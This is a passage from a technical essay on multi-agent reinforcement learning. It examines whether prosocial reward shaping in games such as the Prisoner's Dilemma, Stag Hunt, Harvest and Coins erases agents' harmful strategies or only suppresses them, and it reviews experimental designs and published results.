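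The learning rule alone can therefore make a large difference. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compared softmax policy gradient with Hedge, a rule that adds each action's full payoff to its number regardless of how likely the action is. They tested both rules on matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent chose heads for the first 40 per cent of rounds and tails after that. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best fixed choice. Policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and when they added a third action that always lost, it grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge's regret stayed constant. Useless options may slow adaptation even more in a grid world, where most moves at any moment achieve nothing.

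In the toy model, a Hedge learner would lower θ by hD at every step and go from a probability of 0.999 to one half in 69 steps instead of 10,130. However, this comparison starts both learners at the same probability. Hedge also moves at full speed during shaping, so after N steps of shaping with w = 0.5, it too needs N steps to return. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, found a similar weakness in a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed every 3,000 steps. Hedge slowed markedly after the first change and more after the second because its accumulated values still reflected the old game, while a rule that responds to current payoffs adjusted quickly.

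### Actions the agent never tries

The toy agent's gradient includes the payoff of defecting even in rounds where it cooperates. Most real agents learn only from the actions they take, so an agent that never attacks receives no signal that attacking is now rewarded.

Garg and colleagues show this with three actions, where only the third earns a reward. If the policy puts all its probability on the first, the standard update is exactly zero, even when the rewards are noisy. In one experiment, they started the agent with preferences of 10, 0 and 0, which gives the rewarding action a probability of about 1 in 22,000. If the policy doesn't change, the agent has a more than 95 per cent chance of never trying that action in the run's 1,000 steps. The standard method learned nothing. Learning with exact gradients also failed, so more samples would not have been enough in this case.

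Garg and colleagues' alternative update changes only the preference for the action just taken. Random variation in the reward pushes this preference up and down until the agent happens to try something else. With this update, the agent recovered from the saturated start only when the rewards were noisy. The researchers also tested both methods in MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, and swapped the left and right actions halfway through training. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the alternative recovered but the standard method did not. The difference was smaller in a second control task and with neural networks.

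Designers often add a bonus for entropy, the randomness of a policy, to keep an agent exploring. In the toy model, a bonus with weight τ keeps θ at or below the advantage of cooperating divided by τ. With an advantage of 1 and τ = 0.25, cooperation levels off at 98 per cent, and the agent would return in fewer than 630 steps no matter how long the shaping lasted. Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved that entropy bonuses speed up learning when gradients are exact. Garg and colleagues saw no benefit for the standard method after their swap, so an entropy bonus does not guarantee a quick return in practice.

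Attacks are harder to discover by chance than defection in a matrix game, since they usually take several moves. If hitting a rival requires three particular moves in a row, and the agent makes each with a probability of 1 per cent, it will succeed on average once in a million attempts. In long tasks, an agent may learn slowly even with exact gradients. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed problems in which the number of steps needed to converge grows very rapidly as the agent looks further ahead, even from a favourable starting policy. These problems are worst cases and don't predict how quickly agents will learn in Harvest or Cleanup.

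### Stored skills and worn-out networks

A neural network can also return to an old behaviour faster than the analysis so far suggests. To fire a beam at a rival, a network has to detect the rival, judge its position and turn towards it. If shaping only changed the last step, from "fire" to "don't fire", the network still has these other skills, and a few successful shots may be enough to restore the attack. The relearning saving measures this advantage over an untrained agent.

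Psychologists have long used relearning to detect memories that recall tests miss, and researchers have applied the method to neural networks. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned one language, switched to another and then relearned the first more quickly. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) found that a language model which had partly forgotten an invented fact regained it faster than a matched model that had never learned it, saving about 18 per cent of the updates needed for a completely new fact. Neither result concerns an agent choosing actions for reward. Such an agent has to try the old behaviour before it can relearn it, so saturation may hide a saving.

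Loss of plasticity, a decline in a trained network's ability to learn anything new, works in the other direction. *AltNet* (2025) describes its precise cause as unknown and uses performance as a proxy for the loss. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with varying amounts of noise and found the loss most pronounced early in training. Noise could speed up the loss in harder tasks but help agents stay adaptable in easier ones. Even a short shaping phase might therefore slow an agent's later learning, for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

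Exploration and plasticity problems can be linked. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that draw continuous actions, such as a robot's joint movements, from a bell curve of width σ, which often collapses during training. Under certain conditions, as σ shrinks, the expected size of the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the sharpest curvature of the training objective in proportion to 1/σ². Updates then become unstable and too large, rather than too small as in a saturated softmax policy. Grieco and colleagues also argue that several known remedies for plasticity loss work by indirectly affecting σ.

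An experimenter might try to restore plasticity by raising the learning rate when the shaping stops. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), growth in a network's parameters reduces its effective step size, and raising the learning rate again can restore much of its early ability to learn. But a faster return after such a change would not show that plasticity loss caused the delay, because a larger h also speeds up the return of the toy agent, which is delayed only by saturation.

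### What to compare

A return time means little without a comparison, so a sound measurement needs at least three agents: the shaped agent, an untrained agent with random initial weights, and an agent that has trained selfishly in the same game for just as long. All three then learn from the same reward, with the same algorithm and step size, until they reach the same level of harmful behaviour, such as a set number of hits per episode. Their partners should also behave identically. In Chicken, for instance, whether defecting earns more reward than cooperating depends on what the partner does, so a partner that changes its behaviour also changes D.

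If the experimenter only withdraws the shaping reward, the selfish agent may already be at the target level, in which case its return time is zero. It is then mainly useful for showing how much harm the remaining reward supports. If the experimenter switches to a zero-sum reward, the selfish agent too has something new to learn, so its return time is more informative.

| Return time of the shaped agent | Most likely meaning | Main alternative |
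|---|---|---|
| Shorter than both others | Shaping itself trained the attack, as with the agents that police Harvest | The selfish agent lost more plasticity |
| Close to the selfish agent's, far below the untrained agent's | The skill survived and shaping only suppressed its use | General competence, such as moving and seeing, saved the time |
| Close to the untrained agent's | The skill is gone or never formed | Saturation cancelled out a saving |
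| Longer than both others | Saturation, poor exploration or loss of plasticity | Shaping left habits that interfere with the attack |

The last pattern is easy to mistake for a lasting change of character. Suppose the target in the toy model is 90 per cent defection. A selfish agent already at the target needs no steps, an untrained agent starting at 0.5 cooperation needs 133, and a shaped agent starting at 0.999 cooperation needs about 10,260. The shaped agent takes about 77 times as long as the untrained one, although they differ only in their starting probability of cooperation.

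Further tests can separate the explanations. To check for saturation, the experimenter can make the agents' starting action probabilities equal, for example by flattening the shaped agent's policy before timing begins. If the shaped agent then attacks within a few updates, it had kept the skill. Forcing every agent to make a few successful attacks would remove the difference in exploration. Loss of plasticity, unlike loss of the attack skill, should also slow the learning of a new, harmless task.

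A shaped agent might return to attacking faster than an untrained one because of general competence, and Zhou's design suggests how to control for this. It compared a model that had learned a fact with two controls. The first saw the same names and answers without the fact that linked them, and the second learned a wrong answer to the same question. The second control relearned no faster than the first, so practice with the question alone did not explain the saving. The equivalent in Harvest would be an agent trained for just as long with a beam that had no effect, so that it learned to move and find apples but never learned to profit from a hit. If the shaped agent returns to attacking no faster than this one, its advantage over an untrained agent does not show that it kept a harmful skill.

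Each kind of agent also needs several independent runs. Zhou found that models with identical histories but different random seeds differed by more than the margin set in advance for treating two histories as equivalent. Experimenters should measure the harm itself often enough to catch a sudden rise. *Lost but not erased* tested its speech models every 100 steps and interpolated to find when each reached a fixed accuracy. Measuring attacks only every 100 steps could miss the difference between an agent that needs five updates and one that needs fifty.

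## Tests of trained agents with learning switched off

Measuring a return time means training the agent further. A frozen-policy test needs no further training and shows what the agent does now.

### Why deleting the reward usually changes nothing

A reward ablation tests whether an agent still cooperates after the shaping reward is removed. With learning switched off, removing the reward cannot change most agents' behavior, because reward affects their policies only through training.

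McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents of this kind. Each has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward so that the algorithm can reinforce actions that turn out better than expected. Agent i's reward is

$$U_i = r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta$$

where r̄₋ᵢ is the average payoff of the other players and the angle θ sets how much they count. At θ = 0° the agent is selfish. At 45° both weights are about 0.71, which is reward sharing with w = 0.5 apart from a constant factor. Only the critic uses this reward, while the actor works from an image of the game. If an experimenter changed θ from 45° to 0° after training, every action probability would stay the same, so continued cooperation would tell us nothing new about the agent.

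Some agents do respond. A policy may take its social preferences as an input, for example a number for how much its partner's payoff counts, and changing that number can change its behaviour at once. An agent can also respond if it works out the value of each action at the moment of choice. Suppose it keeps separate estimates of its own and its partner's future payoffs and combines them:

$$Q_w(s,a) = (1-w)\,Q_{\text{own}}(s,a) + w\,Q_{\text{partner}}(s,a)$$

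In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, when the partner cooperates, the agent's two estimates are 3 and 3 for cooperating and 4 and 0 for defecting. At w = 0.5, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 2. At w = 0, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 4, so the agent defects on its next move without learning anything. An agent that had stored only the combined values, 3 and 2, could not recover the separate estimates, so it would keep cooperating.

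In longer games, changing the weight may only partly change the agent's behaviour, because its estimates depend on how it was behaving when it formed them. An agent that cleans in Cleanup may have learned how many apples it will eat if it goes to the orchard now and returns to cleaning afterwards. With w at 0 it may leave the river sooner, but it has no estimate of how many apples it would eat if it stayed in the orchard permanently.

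A planning agent avoids this problem by using a model of the game to predict the results of sequences of moves. If the model predicts the beam's effects correctly, the agent could attack immediately after a switch to zero-sum reward, even if it had never hit anyone before. Changing the reward need not remove the agent's harmful skill, because that skill is in the model.

### Habit and goal pursuit

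Psychologists use a devaluation test to find out whether an animal is acting out of habit or pursuing a goal. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat cannot learn during the test that the lever leads to food it no longer wants. If the rat presses less than one whose food kept its value, it had been pressing to get the food, but if it presses just as much, pressing has become a habit.

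The equivalent test for a shaped agent sets the weight on others' payoffs to zero while learning is off. This works only with agents that can respond to the weight, and the experimenter has to know which action then earns the most reward.

| Behaviour once the weight is zero | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The agent defects or attacks at once | The harmful behaviour was available, and the weight on others' payoffs had held it back |
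| The agent cooperates although defecting would pay more | Cooperation is a habit, or the agent has no workable alternative |
| The agent cooperates and defecting would pay less | Habit and goal pursuit predict the same behaviour, so the test cannot separate them |

The last case occurs in a Stag Hunt with a cooperative partner, or in a repeated game where the partner retaliates. Even the second case does not show that the agent has lost a skill, since habit can keep an agent from using a skill it still has.

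With learning switched off, changing the reward does not change how an ordinary policy network responds to a given situation. In this sense, all its behavior is habit. A habit can still depend on the situation. For example, an agent may fire only at partners that have fired first, and the experimenter has to test it with different partners to find this habit.

### Baker's randomised preferences

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, changed both the agents' preferences and their partners. In training, every episode began by dividing the players into random groups. Players in the same group shared rewards in random proportions, and a player alone in its group kept its own. Agent i's reward was

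$$R_i' = \sum_j T_{ij}R_j$$

where T is the table of shares and each of its rows adds up to 1. Agents did not see T itself. Each received a noisy reading of it, together with a number for how noisy the reading was. The noise level varied independently between agents, from zero up to a limit σ_max, so one player might know that the two shared rewards while the other could not tell. Baker reasoned that an agent unsure whether another is friend or foe has to react to what the other does.

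In the test, each agent kept all of its own reward and received an exact reading of this setting. This was the original, selfish game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each player 2, mutual defection gave each 0, and a lone defector got 4 while the other player got −2. Training episodes had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, and test episodes lasted exactly ten rounds. The agents saw both players' previous actions and the round number, but not when the game would end.

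Baker reports averages over ten independent training runs. Agents trained only on their own payoffs ended up always defecting. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves in the selfish game, but defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They could still punish and did so selectively, though punishing in a matrix game only requires choosing to defect.

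Self-interest is enough to explain this punishment without spite, because defecting against a constant defector earns 0 and cooperating earns −2. Cooperation with the constant cooperator is harder to explain from the payoffs, because it earns 2 per round and defecting would earn 4. However, the agent has no information that rules out retaliation by this partner.

Training with more uncertainty (a higher σ_max) led to cooperation sooner, and reciprocity was stable only with some uncertainty. Reciprocity never emerged when players in a group always shared rewards almost equally and knew it. It also failed to emerge when both players had the same noisy information, and those players went back to defecting. Letting agents sometimes play against older versions of the policies also helped.

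### Reputation among three players

In a second set of tests, three agents took turns playing the same game in pairs while the third watched. The experimenter replaced one agent with a constant defector or a constant cooperator. The agent under test only watched until the last round, when it played the replacement for the first time. Agents trained with uncertain preferences usually defected against the defector and cooperated with the cooperator. Selfish agents never learned to do this, and neither did agents trained with random preferences but exact knowledge of them.

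A harder test measured whether agents remember a good partner. The tested agent first played a few rounds with another trained agent, then watched that agent play a constant defector, and finally faced both. Ideally it would cooperate with its old partner and defect against the defector. But the old partner may have just defected against the defector, so an agent that judged others only by their latest move would wrongly punish it. The tested agent cooperated more with the old partner, by up to 60 per cent in some runs, but far from perfectly. Only agents that had trained with uncertainty and often met older policies learned to track reputation at all.

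So an agent with learning switched off can be harmless to all the agents it usually meets and still punish an unfamiliar one based on what it has seen. Testing it with copies of itself would not reveal this.

### Why this was not a clean removal

Baker points out that the selfish game is within the range of games the agents trained on. It may have been common. Two players can form either one group of two or two groups of one, and the method chooses between these divisions with equal probability. By this rule, half of all two-player training episodes had no reward sharing, although the agents usually received only a noisy signal of this. The learning algorithm was therefore training them partly on their own payoffs throughout.

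Cooperation can also be an equilibrium under those payoffs. A 10 per cent chance of ending after each round works like a discount factor of 0.9, and the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation in this game at any discount factor of at least 0.5. Random preferences may have helped the agents find a good equilibrium that selfish learners miss, without giving them a concern for others that persists after the reward for it is removed.

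A cleaner removal would be to train agents only with w between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 and then set the input to 0. But that value would be outside the network's training range, so its behaviour might reflect poor extrapolation more than any disposition. Keeping selfish episodes in training avoids that problem, but it also trains the selfish behaviour directly.

The same difficulty affects Baker's most violent game, *Oasis*, where three agents need food to survive, can attack each other, and have only enough food for two. Selfish agents died often, with deaths spread fairly evenly among them. Agents trained with random preferences died less often and earned more, but in some settings one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of an episode's deaths, which suggests that the other two had formed a coalition and kept it away from the food. Prosocial training had made attacks more selective without removing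 them. This is unsurprising, because three players can be grouped in three kinds of ways, one of which has two players sharing rewards and the third alone. About a third of the training episodes would have rewarded a pair for ganging up on an outsider.

Baker also mentions, without detailed results, that agents in the selfish game generally did better when told their readings were uncertain, even though the readings were exact. A frozen agent's behavior can therefore depend on what it is told about its preferences as well as on the preferences themselves.

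### Agents with adjustable cooperativeness

Tunable agents are designed to have this dependence. In *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021) built them for a simplified version of Wolfpack, a hunting game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Two wolves chase a randomly moving prey. A wolf scores a lone capture if it catches the prey while the other wolf is out of range, and both score a team capture if they are near the prey together. Small penalties discourage delay and running into walls.

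The network takes the weights on these rewards as an input. In each of 80,000 training episodes, every wolf drew its weight for lone captures from five values between 0 and 0.97, and nearly all the remaining weight went to team captures. After training, O'Callaghan and Mannion varied the weights and ran 250 episodes at each setting. The wolves made more team captures as the weight on team captures increased. This held at intermediate weights they had never trained on and after a third wolf was added. When the weight was on lone captures, the wolves raced each other to the prey.

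The same network can therefore produce both cooperative and competitive behaviour, and its return time is zero because changing an input restores competition immediately. But these wolves had practised competing throughout training. An agent shaped with a single fixed reward has no such input and may not have had that practice.

The wolves are also an imperfect model of prosocial shaping. A team capture rewards a wolf for its own part in a joint success, not for its partner's payoff. The measured payoffs also did not form a social dilemma, because cooperating earned a wolf the most reward whatever the other wolf did. Wolfpack gave the wolves no way to attack each other, though racing for the prey might be called defection.

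Tests with learning switched off should include partners from separate training runs, because identical copies of an agent can score poorly even when they are not reluctant to cooperate. Among the comparison agents, which had fixed weights, two copies of the same cooperative network often moved onto the same square, where each could see only one wolf. They then made identical moves until the episode ended and caught little. Partners trained from different random seeds did not get stuck.

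A prompt can set a language model's strategy, as weights do in other trained agents. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) used one model for both cooperators and defectors, changing only the role description and keeping the payoffs the same.

### Prosocial agents meet people

McKee and colleagues tested whether trained dispositions carry over to human partners. In their game, Coins, two players of different colours collect coins of either colour. Every coin earns its collector 1 point, but collecting a coin of the other player's colour takes 2 points from that player. At θ = 45°, the collector's shaped reward rises by about 0.71 for a coin of its own colour and falls by the same amount for a coin of the other player's colour.

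When trained with copies of themselves, the selfish agents took coins of both colours, and their combined score stayed near zero. This is expected if half the coins are mismatched, because each coin then adds 1 point to the combined score and subtracts an average of 1. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to leave the other player's coins alone and had a much higher combined score.

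Across three studies, 501 people played with these agents, some of which made random moves half the time. In the first study, people rated the prosocial agents 2.5 for warmth on average and the selfish ones 0.75, on a five-point scale that apparently ran from 0 to 4. Some described the selfish agents as hostile. Others felt guilty about taking coins from a prosocial agent because it was so easy. In the third study, people played one round and then chose whether to play another with the same agent or play alone. Each extra point of warmth roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent.

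Strangers could thus clearly see the difference between the agents, although the prosocial reward could no longer change the agents' behavior. The evidence is indirect, because McKee and colleagues report people's ratings and scores, not how many of the people's coins the agents took. They do not mention any learning during these games, so the policies were presumably frozen.

The prosocial agents surely kept the skill needed for harm. Stepping onto another player's coin takes the same movements as stepping onto one's own, which the agents did all the time. Shaping had changed which coins they went for. In Coins, then, agents can behave well towards strangers and still be fully able to harm them.

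### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Harmlessness can also leave an agent open to exploitation. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, using over 80 scenarios. Each scenario puts the agents in a familiar game with background players they have never met. The agents cannot learn during a test. They outnumber the background players in some scenarios and are outnumbered in others.

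The experiment compared three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial one that trained on the group's average reward. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower. In the Melting Pot version of Stag Hunt, for example, two of the prosocial variants scored about as well as their selfish counterparts when playing with their training partners, but much closer to random play when playing with strangers. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only cooperative strategies in training, so defectors could exploit them.

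This does not show that the agents had lost the ability to defect. In that game, players collect "stag" or "hare" items and then meet in pairs, with payoffs that depend on what each has collected. A player carrying only stag items gets 4 from another stag player and nothing from a hare player. Hare items are no harder to pick up than stag items, but players cannot see what others carry, so they must watch what others collect to protect themselves. A prosocial agent would get the same score whether it failed to notice a defector or noticed and cooperated anyway.

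The strangers generally earned more when they played with prosocial agents. In Melting Pot's version of Chicken they earned much more, though their earnings were somewhat less equal, probably because not every stranger found a cooperator to exploit. The exceptions were cooking and chemistry games where the prosocial agents had failed to learn their task and made poor partners. In Clean Up, the usual pattern in the agents' own scores was reversed, and only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Selfish training in that game had not produced a policy that was useful even to the selfish agents themselves.

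Together with Baker's results, these tests suggest that the variety of training matters as much as the prosocial reward. Agents that always shared rewards tended to cooperate with everyone, while agents whose sharing varied learned to cooperate conditionally. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) limits this conclusion. Its agents trained against partners with many different social preferences, and they learned to adapt in games such as Chicken and Stag Hunt, where the best action depends on the partner. In other games they settled on one unconditional policy and did badly with new partners. A Prisoner's Dilemma against partners that never retaliate would have this effect, because defection earns the highest reward against all of them.

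A designer can also build the conditional response into an agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, constructed agents that start by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation and later try to return to cooperation. Baker groups them with agents that learn separate cooperative and competitive policies and switch between them. Such an agent always has a competitive policy available, but a test with only cooperators would not reveal it.

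Scores alone are a poor measure of harm, because an agent can score badly without attacking others or score well by exploiting them. *SocialJax* (2025), a newer set of environments, includes measures of cooperative and competitive behaviour, so experimenters could record frozen agents' behaviour as well as their scores.

### What a harmless record leaves open

Tests with learning switched off measure an agent's current disposition in the situations tested. A harmful response in any of them is good evidence that the agent has a harmful disposition. Consistently harmless behavior is weaker evidence that it has none, because the experimenter may not have tried a partner that would provoke an attack.

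Melting Pot offers a way to search for such partners. Leibo and colleagues trained agents called exploiters directly on the test scenarios to estimate the highest possible score. An experimenter could similarly freeze a shaped agent and train a partner that is rewarded for every attack it provokes. If the partner still provoked no attacks after long training, the harmless record would be stronger evidence that the shaped agent retained no harmful strategy.

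A short test can miss rare defection. In the previous section's toy model, an agent that cooperates 99.9 per cent of the time takes about ten times as long to return to defecting as one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. In a frozen test of 100 rounds, the more cooperative agent has a 90 per cent chance of never defecting, and the other has a 37 per cent chance. A test with no defections would therefore leave the return time uncertain by a factor of about ten. The experimenter can get a better estimate by reading the action probabilities directly from the network, which takes no extra effort in a simulation.

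Even knowing an agent's exact action probabilities would not be enough to predict how quickly harm returns in a game like Harvest. An agent that can still aim the beam and one that has lost the skill might fire it with the same tiny probability in every situation, and their behaviour would then be indistinguishable with learning off.

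## Experiments that withdraw the incentive and keep training

Two agents that never attack while learning is switched off may differ in how soon they attack once training resumes. Testing this requires removing the incentive to cooperate and continuing to train. Baumann and colleagues did this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, with learners simple enough that we can infer much of what happened from the final figures.

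### A planner that stops paying

Both players initially cooperate a quarter of the time. A third agent, the planner, observes their actions and can add or subtract up to 3 points from either player's payoff. It estimates how an adjustment would change each player's next learning step, and learns to make the adjustments that most increase the players' combined payoff, minus a small penalty for making them. Baumann and colleagues point out that an unrestricted planner could give each player a bonus equal to the other's payoff, which would make any game fully cooperative. This would be a form of reward sharing, but the planner can also adjust payoffs in other ways.

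The players trained for 4,000 episodes with the planner active, then for another 4,000 without it. The middle three columns below give the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten runs. The last column follows from the combined payoffs that Baumann and colleagues report.

| Game | Both cooperate, no planner | Both cooperate, with planner | Both cooperate, after switch-off | Average player's cooperation after switch-off |
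|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 15% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 76% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

As the equilibrium analysis predicts, cooperation collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, partly survived in Chicken and became slightly firmer in the Stag Hunt.

The planner was handing out very little in rewards or punishments by the time it stopped. It had begun by rewarding cooperation, but once the players cooperated almost always, punishing the rare defections took smaller incentives, and the total it needed to hand out fell towards zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation still depended on the threat of punishment, even though the planner almost never had to carry it out.

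### An unfinished return in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The combined payoff suggests that the return to defection was less complete than the 0.48 per cent rate of mutual cooperation implies. In this game, each act of cooperation adds 2 points to the combined payoff, whatever the other player does, and two constant defectors earn 2 points between them. The combined payoff averaged 2.60 after the incentive was removed, so the average player was still cooperating 15 per cent of the time.

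The two players in a run can't always have returned to defection at the same pace. If they had, an average cooperation rate of 15 per cent would imply mutual cooperation of at least 2.25 per cent, almost five times the reported figure. In some runs, one player must have gone back to defecting well before the other and exploited the other's cooperation in the meantime. The combined payoff also varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.69.

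Small differences in cooperation rates when the incentive is withdrawn could produce such a gap. By the return-time formula, a player that cooperates 99.5 per cent of the time takes about 1.6 times as long to fall to 50 per cent as one that cooperates 99.2 per cent of the time.

The formula predicts absolute timing less accurately. For the step size of 0.01 that Baumann and colleagues used, it predicts that a typical player will take about 16,000 episodes to drop to cooperating only half the time, but their players took fewer than 4,000. The players that never met a planner also moved towards defection about four times faster than the formula implies, so the actual learning steps were probably larger than those in the toy model. After correcting for this, the formula puts the halfway point near episode 4,000, which is somewhat later than the results suggest but the right order of magnitude.

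### Is the Chicken result a resting point?

The Chicken figure of 53.8 per cent has a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points across the ten runs. The groups may have settled into partial cooperation, or their behaviour may still have been changing when the experiment ended.

At two of Chicken's three equilibria, one player exploits the other, so mutual cooperation never occurs. At the third, both players randomise and mutual cooperation occurs in four ninths of episodes (44 per cent). If every run had settled at one of these equilibria, the average rate of mutual cooperation could not have exceeded 44 per cent, so at least some runs were still in transition.

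The average combined payoff supports the same conclusion. It is reported as 5.73, higher than the 5.5 when one player exploits the other and the 5.33 when both randomise. We should also expect a slow return because defecting against a near-certain cooperator gains half a point in Chicken, compared with a full point in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the gain shrinks as the partner begins to defect too.

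In the runs without a planner, the figures imply that after 4,000 episodes one player cooperated about 98 per cent of the time and the other about 4 per cent, which is close to an equilibrium in which one player exploits the other. This suggests that the other runs were moving towards the same outcome. Groups that start from full cooperation might stay for a while near the point where both players randomise, but learning pushes them away from it as soon as the players differ slightly. With more training, mutual cooperation would probably have kept falling towards zero.

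Baumann and colleagues report the players' state at the end of the second phase but not how they reached it, so this remains an inference. A curve of each player's cooperation over, say, 40,000 further episodes would confirm or refute it. The curve would also show which player loses. At the exploitative equilibrium, the group's total payoff falls by only half a point, but the cooperator's payoff drops from 3 to 2 while the defector's rises to 3.5.

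### Learners with nothing to forget

In the Stag Hunt, players trained without a planner ended up defecting almost always, while those that had trained with one cooperated almost always, although both groups finished training under the same payoffs. This learning experiment shows hysteresis, but the effect depends on the planner first getting the group to cooperate. When Baumann and colleagues allowed the planner only to move points between players, mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt averaged 69 per cent with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, which suggests that about three runs in ten never reached cooperation and so would have had none to preserve after the planner was removed.

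None of these results shows whether shaping removes a harmful skill or only suppresses it, because each player is only a single probability. Two players with the same probability relearn defection equally fast, even if one has been through 4,000 episodes with the incentive and the other has just been created. The experiment is a good way to measure how quickly payoffs move that probability back toward defection.

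Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tried the planner on more complex learners. Two neural networks, each with a hidden layer of 64 units, played Coins on a 3 × 3 grid. In this game, taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose points. The planner did not reliably get them to cooperate. Across five runs of 250,000 episodes, cooperation was usually higher than one would expect from players that take every coin, but it varied widely, and in one run a player did much worse than it would have done without any cooperation. Baumann judged the training brittle. He did not switch the planner off in this game, and the uneven cooperation would have made the result hard to interpret.

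### A tax that stayed in place

In another experiment, players in a Prisoner's Dilemma kept cooperating after a bonus for cooperation ended. *Data sharing games* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2021) models a citizen who can sell good or worthless data and a company that can either pay for the data and protect it or do neither. The payoffs are T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. A regulator taxes both players and splits the proceeds equally between them, and for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds it also pays both a bonus whenever they cooperate.

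The tax continued, however, and it is a prosocial reward in its own right. If both players pay tax at rate x, player i ends up with

$$\tilde r_i = \left(1-\tfrac{x}{2}\right)r_i + \tfrac{x}{2}\,r_j$$

which is reward sharing with w = x/2. In this game cooperation becomes dominant once w exceeds one sixth, that is, once the tax rate exceeds one third. The regulator could set any rate up to one half. Gallego and colleagues therefore withdrew one incentive and left in place another that may have been sufficient by itself.

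However, the tax without the bonus had not produced full cooperation. In those runs the average payoff settled at about 3, midway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. In a Stag Hunt, a bonus could push the players into a cooperative state that the tax then maintained. But greed and fear are equal in this game, so at any fixed tax rate either cooperation or defection is dominant, and the players' history shouldn't matter in the long run. The players can't retaliate either, since each has just one adjustable number per action and no memory of earlier rounds. Two explanations remain. The regulator was itself learning and may have arrived at a higher tax in the runs with a bonus, or the players may have become so firmly cooperative that 500 rounds were too few for defection to return. Gallego and colleagues plot the average payoff but not the tax rate, which would help to decide between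 these.

They also ran the bonus without the tax, and the players failed to cooperate even while the regulator was paying the bonus. They conclude that players need the tax both to learn cooperation and to maintain it, but only the first conclusion follows, because the players never developed any cooperation to maintain. The bonus failed because a bonus for mutual cooperation gives nothing to a player whose partner defects, and a bonus of 1 only makes cooperating with a cooperator worth as much as exploiting one. Testing whether cooperation needs the tax to last would require removing the tax after the players had learned to cooperate.

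### Gifts that fade on their own

An incentive can also disappear without anyone withdrawing it. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021), selfish agents can give each other part of their reward. In the paper's Stag Hunt, two agents who hunt together earn 2 each, a forager earns 1 whatever the other does, and a lone hunter gets −2, −6 or −10 depending on the version. Each time an agent chooses whether to hunt or forage, it also chooses whether to make a gift of fixed size.

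In a game played once, a gift lowers the giver's reward and brings nothing back, so hunting or foraging without a gift is always better for an agent than doing the same with one. Wang and colleagues prove from this that no agent gives at any equilibrium in which agents don't randomise, and that these equilibria otherwise match those of the original game one for one. Agents can still give while they are learning, but they should stop as they settle on a strategy. Wang and colleagues found that these temporary gifts make agents more likely to settle on hunting together, both in numerical analysis and in experiments with agents trained by deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action.

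They describe gifts as a way to reduce the risk of hunting. Under their formula, though, the partner receives the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift changes the course of learning without making hunting any more attractive relative to foraging.

Once the gifts are removed, only the game's own payoffs reward hunting. With a penalty of −2, an agent should hunt only if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability above three quarters. In the riskiest version, where the penalty is −10, that threshold rises to eleven twelfths. Agents that hunt together nearly every time will meet both thresholds, but in the riskiest version, an agent whose partner forages one time in ten would do better to forage.

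The gifting results add little to what the Stag Hunt already showed about harmful strategies. The agents valued only their own reward throughout, so the experiments never added or removed concern for others. The proof also applies to a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, so gifts can't sustain cooperation. Wang and colleagues add that in repeated games, new equilibria may arise in which an agent's behaviour depends on receiving a gift. Cooperation that depends on gifts could end as soon as the gifts stop.

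Incentives that depend on the partner's action are more powerful, so more cooperation can be lost when they are removed. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that learn how much reward to give others for their actions, taking into account how the reward will change the others' learning. The paper proves that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In another game, one player loses 1 point by pulling a lever so that another can leave through a door and collect 10. The player at the lever earns nothing from the game itself, so if the incentives stopped and training continued, it would do better to stop pulling, however long it had been doing so.

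### From cooperative to competitive Pong

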